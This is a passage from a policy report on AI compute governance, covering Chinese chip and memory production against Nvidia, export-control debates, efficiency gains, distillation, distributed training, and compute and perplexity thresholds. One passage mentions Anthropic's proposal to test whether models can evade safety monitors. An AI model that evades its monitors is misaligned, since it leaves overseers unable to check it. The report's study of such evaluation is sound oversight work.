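| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it acknowledges that this estimate is speculative.

Huawei's 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, in the number format that suits it best, is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT. Huawei compensates by linking more chips, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI considers linking chips Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well such large systems work.

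Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). But Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects its advantage over Huawei per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip likely to approach Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

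**Fabs.** SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, exposing each layer several times to print finer patterns. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

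SMIC probably has enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend processors in large numbers. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors monthly. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which could match SMIC's capacity, according to The Decoder. A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, is reportedly starting 7-nanometre production too.

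Yields, the share of output that works, are harder to establish because SMIC doesn't publish them. One clue is that Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon in each processor from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, that would raise the share of good pieces from 18 to 35 per cent. Many of the larger pieces came from TSMC, which made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He notes that the 950 is less powerful on paper than the chip it replaces, as one would expect if Huawei had lost a better manufacturer.

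**Memory.** In the summer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, began making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's H200 (The Information, *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). By late October it was within two months of regular production, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT therefore needs two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output. Starting production with such a low yield suggests that its customers are desperate or that Beijing is willing to cover the losses.

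CXMT could still grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese supplies on Huawei's side.

A Chinese state-backed company has begun to manufacture DUV lithography machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output of the most useful kind of DUV machine at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. Most Chinese production lines still use machines from ASML or Nikon. China can buy some of ASML's DUV models, but the MATCH Act, now before Congress, is intended to end these sales.

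China has an EUV prototype, but the machine has not made any chips. In October the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source with 90 per cent Chinese parts and an output of 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls a similar announcement about a DUV machine some years ago and has not heard of a factory using it.

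### China's share of world AI compute

Epoch AI converts each chip into the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. By this measure, Huawei's output in 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent. McGuire got a similar figure without relying on Epoch AI's memory model. Using assumptions he considered generous to Huawei, he put Huawei's output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

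To estimate China's share of world output, we have to add the other manufacturers. Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese firms produce, so China as a whole makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from 70 to 95 per cent. If its share of compute is similar, the world makes between 24 and 33 million H100-equivalents, and China's share is 3.3 to 4.5 per cent. China's share could be as high as 7 per cent with the most favourable figure for Huawei, or as low as 2.5 per cent in McGuire's middle case, in which Huawei makes slightly less than 3 per cent as much as Nvidia.

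China's share could fall before it rises. Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If it then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model, its output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's that year. Smuggling more memory or using slower memory would also raise Huawei's output. In the extreme case that it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, its compute output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

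Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory fabs. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be 6 to 9 per cent of Nvidia's.

China owns more compute than its own factories could have supplied. IAPS put its share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 15 per cent in 2025. That share will shrink if China has to rely on its own output. If the installed base doubles every nine months and Chinese firms get only 4 per cent of the new chips, China's share will fall to about 8 per cent within a year. Smuggling could slow the decline considerably. SemiAnalysis' estimate of diverted Nvidia chips, about 1.2 million H100s' worth, is more than China's whole chip industry will make in 2026. But a Bloomberg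 article carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), describes smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest, so the true figure may be much lower.

### Does refusing to sell speed up substitution?

Critics have long worried that export controls help the firms they are meant to hold back. *The Scramble for AI Computing Power* (American Affairs, 2024) called this the main risk of strict controls. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, whose sales then pay for better chips. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in software. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in CANN, the software for programming them, and Huawei's fixes make the chips easier to use.

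Huawei has gained customers. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller designer, are set to dominate the country's AI servers. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the domestic market.

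Supporters of controls reply that Beijing would pay for its own chip industry anyway. It has wanted one since at least 2000, when SMIC began building its first fab, 22 years before the American chip controls. CNAS adds that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips and that buying American ones would not tie Chinese companies to them permanently. On this view, selling chips to China only gives it more compute.

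Thompson proposes a middle course of letting Nvidia sell chips to China and Huawei buy from TSMC, while banning sales of chip-making equipment to Chinese fabs. He argues that customers who can buy good chips have less need of a domestic supplier. He also argues that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's fabs without an invasion, and that China would have a reason to attack them if the United States alone had the most powerful AI and that AI depended on Taiwan. If China also relied on the fabs, it would have a reason to leave them alone.

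Huawei's sales in 2026 give little support to the commercial part of the argument. American chips can slow Huawei only if they leave some of its chips unsold, and Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing component shortages. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips also depends on scarce HBM and on production slots at SMIC.

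But the extra compute could be large. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so these chips would provide almost three times as much compute as all Chinese firms will make in 2026. Actual sales under the H200 licences have been far too small to test either theory. Nvidia sold roughly 80,000 chips in its one quarter of licensed sales, equal to about 7 per cent of China's own output for the year.

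Two things could strengthen the home-market argument. First, scarcity lets Huawei charge more and invest the profits in capacity that will open years from now. Second, once CXMT makes enough HBM, which is unlikely before about 2029, Huawei may have chips to spare, and American chips would begin to replace Huawei's. Even then, Beijing could keep the market for Huawei by refusing imports, as it did with Nvidia's H20. McGuire thinks that refusal was a negotiating tactic, but it showed that Chinese companies can depend on American chips only if both Beijing and Washington allow it.

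TSMC's sales to Huawei don't support Thompson's idea that access creates lasting dependence. Huawei used TSMC's silicon in its best chips, but SMIC kept expanding during that time. When TSMC's supply stopped, SMIC was ready as an alternative and Huawei switched to it, though the new chips were worse.

The case for restricting equipment is stronger. SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density without EUV, and the Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. Seven years later, China has a prototype EUV machine that has not made any chips. Selling equipment did not prevent substitution either, since China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 while developing its own. China may have developed them because it expected further restrictions, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened under free trade.

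None of these figures is evidence for or against Thompson's argument about war. Someone who thinks denying China chips makes an attack on Taiwan much more likely could accept all of them and still want to sell chips to China.

### How long might each chokepoint last?

New suppliers will break into some steps of the supply chain sooner than others. The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence above and assume that the United States and its allies keep their controls in place.

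| Step | One firm dominates until | Allied countries can deny China a good substitute until |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and software | 2028–30 (Nvidia) | Already weak for running models; 2028–31 for training |
| Leading-edge fabs | 2030–35 (TSMC) | 2034–41 |
| High-bandwidth memory | No single firm does | 2029–32 for sufficient volume; later for the newest types |
| DUV lithography | 2030–35 (ASML) | 2030–35 |
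| EUV lithography | 2033–40 (ASML) | 2033–40 |

Chinese engineers can already design a competitive processor, within the limits of what SMIC can manufacture. The remaining obstacle in design is the software for training models. Developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's chips and run the finished models on Chinese ones. If a leading Chinese developer trained its best model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, the chokepoint in chip design would be nearly gone.

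The fab estimate is the lithography estimate plus about a year for chip makers to reach good yields. Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips and does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking also lowers yield, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from the largest AI chips would.

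Memory has the most predictable timetable, because CXMT already has a product and mainly needs better yields and more wafers. The gap in usable HBM would still be about elevenfold in 2028, based on Epoch AI's figures.

Forecasts vary most for lithography. Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV machines to be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones by 2030. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) reports a professor's view that China could have its own equivalent of ASML within a decade. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because machines can stay pre-commercial for years, as ASML's own EUV machines did for 13.

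If China's prototype is about where ASML was in 2006, taking the same 13 years as ASML would lead to 2039. China could go faster because it knows which approach worked, can hire experienced people and has a government that will pay for failures. Halving the time would give 2032 or 2033. The DUV machines now leaving a Chinese factory suggest that the mid-2030s may be too late an estimate for that step.

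All these dates assume that engineers will work about as fast as they have in the past. AI systems that can do much of the research could bring them forward, especially in chip design and software, where a computer can test an idea in hours. These systems would help less with lithography, because a new machine still has to expose wafers in a fab for months before anyone knows whether it is reliable.

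## How fast does efficiency reduce the need for scarce chips?

Some chokepoints in chip production may last into the late 2030s, but they help oversight only while a dangerous AI system requires more chips than people can easily get. The number required depends on which systems a government is worried about. As Sastry and colleagues expected, efficiency gains steadily undermine a plan to keep one capability rare, but do much less harm to a plan to watch the frontier (the most capable models of the day).

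### Old capabilities spread, but large spenders reach new ones first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(money spent)).

Here f_h stands for hardware and f_a for algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching levels nobody has reached before.

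Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and the cost falls by 73 per cent a year. A company with $50 million could reach it in about 2.3 years, and a university group with $1 million in about 5.3 years. By the time the company does, $1 billion will buy 20 times as much effective compute as it does now, so the original developer will probably have something better. Its lead will be larger if its budget has grown. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest spenders.

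They conclude that overseeing large spenders can address the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare defences. But a lead is not always useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leaders' results on that task and everyone else catches up. Attackers also have the advantage in some fields. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

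The basic argument assumes that everyone gets the same improvements and trains their own models. In practice, leading developers keep many algorithms secret, which slows their spread. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, others get its capabilities without paying to train it.

### What a shortage adds to the cost

Take a $100 million training run. If the compute needed for the same capability halves every eight months, and performance per dollar rises by 30 per cent a year, the cost after t years is

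$100 million ÷ (2^(1.5t) × 1.3^t).

After three years, algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22.6, and hardware has cut the price of each operation by a factor of about 2.2, so the run costs about $2 million. If a shortage keeps the price of an operation flat for all three years, the run costs about $4.4 million.

With improving hardware, the cost would have reached $4.4 million after about two years and five months, so three years of flat prices delay the spread of this capability by seven months. Doubling the price would cancel eight months of algorithmic progress, and the 38 per cent rise in H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 cancelled less than four months.

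A shortage could have a larger effect by slowing research, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If the shortage stretched the halving time from eight months to twelve, the run would still cost $12.5 million after three years of flat prices. Greater efficiency also won't necessarily end the shortage, because cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it.

### Newer estimates of both rates

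The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gave a range of 5 to 14 months. Most later estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and compares models' scores with their training compute. It finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell about ninefold a year for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

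The hardware rate has changed less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of 1.3 times a year, while Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years, or about 1.41 times a year. At the faster rate, the $100 million run would cost about $1.6 million after three years instead of $2 million.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after three years, hardware improving | Cost after three years, prices flat | Delay from flat prices |
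|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (very small runs) | $18.5 million | $40.7 million | 17 months |
| 2.83-fold (halving every eight months) | $2.0 million | $4.4 million | 7 months |
| 9-fold | $62,000 | $137,000 | 4 months |

The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract what extra compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to algorithms, including any gains from better training data. The ninefold rate also comes from a short and unusually fast period, so the $62,000 figure illustrates the uncertainty more than it forecasts the future.

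The slow rate in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which finds that large training runs have gained far more than small ones. Earlier research put the gain over about a decade at 22,000-fold, which is close to the eight-month rate. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. The switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, explains 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale.

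Pilz and colleagues' access effect is therefore weaker for someone with a few old chips than for a company with a few million dollars. But 10^16 operations is a billionth of the European threshold of 10^25, so the slow rate is weak evidence about the runs that worry regulators.

The scale effect might seem to favour limits on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, which amounts to

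capability = T × min(A, T),

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a freeze on compute would eventually freeze capability. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept getting larger computers. Under a lasting limit, they might find methods that make better use of small ones, and the limit would gradually lose its effect.

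### The frontier used less compute than outsiders thought

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. This growth is the reason to expect leading developers to remain few and easy to find.

Anthropic weakened that expectation on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used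 more. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and thinks new methods could now produce an equally capable model with about 10^26.

Frontier models are still expensive to develop, but companies can advance the frontier without training a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's law covers a company once it trains, or starts to train, one model above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore remain covered even if many of its strongest models did not count as "frontier models" under the law.

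The disclosure also makes it harder to choose a threshold, because no fixed number can both keep covering one particular capability and cover only the leading developers. Within three years, a legislature would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^24 to keep covering the capability at the eight-month rate, or raise it to about 1.25 × 10^28 to cover only the leading developers on the fivefold trend.

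The same arithmetic applies to rules that count chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit at about 760 H100s. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after just under four years, 760 H100s could produce the same capability in 90 days. If it falls ninefold a year, they could do so after 22 months.

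### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer some abilities for a tiny fraction of what they cost to develop. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, to train a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition for American students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the resulting model solved 47 per cent.

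Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues went further in *s1* (2025). They trained a model of the same size on 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At the efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, that is about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold. But the base model, from Alibaba, was already strong. Training it had taken around 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the threshold.

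Distillation has limits. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models cheaply trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its confident style but gained little knowledge or ability beyond what their training examples covered. The later successes came mostly in mathematics and code, where worked solutions teach a method. Distillation also requires an existing model to copy, so it helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead.

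A training-compute threshold misses most of this transfer from teacher model to student model, because the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that adds little. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them took about 6 × 10^20 operations.

New York's legislature tried to deal with this in a June 2025 bill that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The compute for the s1 model cost far less, so the bill would not have covered it. Leading developers can do more by watching for customers who collect a model's answers in bulk, but this doesn't help if they have already published that model's parameters.

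### Splitting a training run

Training normally needs chips in one place because they exchange results after every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this communication by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combined their changes. With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

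In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing. The run took around 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Google had already trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, but these were huge and connected by fast private links. There is good evidence that developers can split a frontier run among a few large sites, but much less that they can do so among dozens of small ones.

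Splitting a run across several buildings does not change how many operations it takes, so the developer's legal duties stay the same. But it does make a developer who ignores those duties harder to catch. The 43,000 H100s in the earlier example could sit in 58 buildings with about 750 chips each. Each building would draw roughly a megawatt, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use.

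Barnett lists possible responses, including a cap on the total memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower limit on their size, and checks by internet providers for suspicious traffic. Each would be more intrusive than watching a few large data centres, and he acknowledges that a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. But the developer would still have to obtain 43,000 chips. Distributed training therefore makes a hidden run harder to find, but export controls and sales records still have some use.

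### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could often get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer.

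Training a model with less compute and using more for each answer suits someone who needs relatively few answers. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^14 operations, and a developer trains with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 but uses 30 times as much compute per answer. The extra compute used to run the model cancels the saving in training after about 31 billion answers. A popular chatbot might reach that number within weeks, but a criminal group that wanted a million answers would need only 3 × 10^21 operations to generate them, or about 28 hours on 100 H100s.

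A training threshold excludes the compute used to run a model, so a model below the threshold can still become more capable after its release if it is run with more compute. Barnett suggests that running models at a dangerous scale might require clusters so large that governments would already be monitoring them. That is plausible for tasks that need thousands of copies of a model at once, but not for generating the million answers in the example.

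Barnett also warns that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running the finished model takes only a few, so he proposes to stop dangerous models from being trained at all. His plan would ban training above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt to advanced AI development, but someone who opposes a halt could still accept his point that training is much easier to control than use.

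### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the models that matter. One of her examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released the year before that was more than 20 times larger. Llama 3 8B also took about a fifth of the compute to train, as estimated from the two models' sizes and amounts of training data.

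Hooker added that training FLOP does not count the gains from tools, longer reasoning and other improvements made after training, and that no one had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold. She recommended thresholds that move with each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude guide to risk, but said it works as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it fairly cheaply. They argued that crossing a threshold should lead to tests of the model, and that the results should decide what safeguards it needs.

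This answers much of Hooker's criticism, since a filter can be useful without measuring danger accurately. But it has to catch the models that need testing. By Anthropic's account, a filter at 10^26 would have missed most of its 2026 models, while the European filter, ten times lower, probably caught many of them.

Lawmakers have mostly kept their thresholds and added other tests. In Europe, the Commission can apply the strictest duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its abilities or number of users. A developer above that threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risks the duties address. Guidelines from July 2025 treat models above roughly 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if they can generate text, images or video. They also make a company responsible for someone else's model if it modifies that model with more than a third of the original training compute, which is far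 more than distillation on the scale of s1 would use.

California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while those above only the compute threshold must produce a shorter report, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening small start-ups.

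By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Its first report is due less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The choice will matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

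Some states have considered thresholds based on spending instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. Coverage under a spending test depends on the price of compute, which scarcity raises. The 94 million H100-hours in a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $520 million at $5.60 an hour and $94 million at $1, so a glut could bring a developer under the $100 million threshold even if its model stayed the same.

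### Limits based on perplexity

Another response to rising efficiency is to measure models instead of chips. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and perplexity measures how well those probabilities match what follows. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

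Under the proposal, each developer would commit not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such limits.

More efficient algorithms do not help a developer avoid a limit on loss, because a developer that reaches the limit with a tenth of the usual compute has still reached it. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this argument in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The employee called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

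OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

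The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase and acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the shape of the curve.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss would be a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning then adds much of the model's skill at science and programming without lowering the loss. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

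| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were nearly equal, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and used Anthropic's scores, but the loss figures are OpenAI's own.

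Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would be easy to game. It could lead developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make the models less safe. A developer might also exclude text that resembles the test from pretraining and add it later. A shared limit would also need a shared test, because each company now measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

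Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measurements would reflect the gains from distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that a count of training FLOP leaves out.

Measuring capability can replace a compute threshold only for companies that let auditors in. A developer training in secret would report neither its loss nor its test scores, so a government would have to find it through its chips, its electricity use or an informant. Oversight of developers that don't admit auditors still depends on dangerous training requiring enough chips for someone to notice.

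## How long did earlier controls on scarce strategic goods last?

Governments have tried before to limit what other countries could do by controlling a physical good that few could supply. The closest precedent for AI chips is the American effort to restrict exports of fast computers in the 1990s, when officials had to raise their limits repeatedly to keep up with machines already on sale. Controls on uranium enrichment have lasted more than 50 years, despite serious failures. China's 2010 restrictions on rare earths lost their effect on prices within about two years, yet China could still stop car factories in 2025 by restricting the same metals.

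### Supercomputers and a limit that kept moving

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 whose members could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, sellers needed approval to export almost any computer to a communist country. Then manufacturers around the world began selling personal computers by the millions, and nobody could track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department began dropping the approval requirement for personal computers, starting with a group of models that included the IBM PC-XT.

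In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of the fastest computers, agreed to control exports of them jointly. At first they used a list of about ten models. In 1991 they switched to a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials could calculate from a computer's hardware. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the limits that followed.

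| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 2 years 8 months |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1 year 11 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years 3 months |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer regardless of the export destination. The later ones applied to civilian buyers in about 50 countries that worried the US government, including China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits, which started at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and lasted until August 2000. The last row ends in April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure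 based on trillions of operations per second.

Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling every 13 months on average. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about as fast as a machine that had needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

The law could not keep pace with advances in computing. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above a set speed to a country of concern, and Congress made the president wait six months before raising that notification level. The level was due to reach 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001, but by then the president had already raised the licence limit to 85,000.

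### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tried to work out where a limit on computer exports could sensibly be set. The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the study from Stanford University. It starts from three premises: some important military task must need a very fast computer, a country of concern must have the skills to use one for that task, and the machines must have features that make control possible.

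They tested the last premise with a "lower bound of controllability", the performance below which no tolerable effort can keep computers from a country that wants them. They set it at the performance of the best machine that countries of concern already had or the fastest Western machine that nobody could track, whichever was faster.

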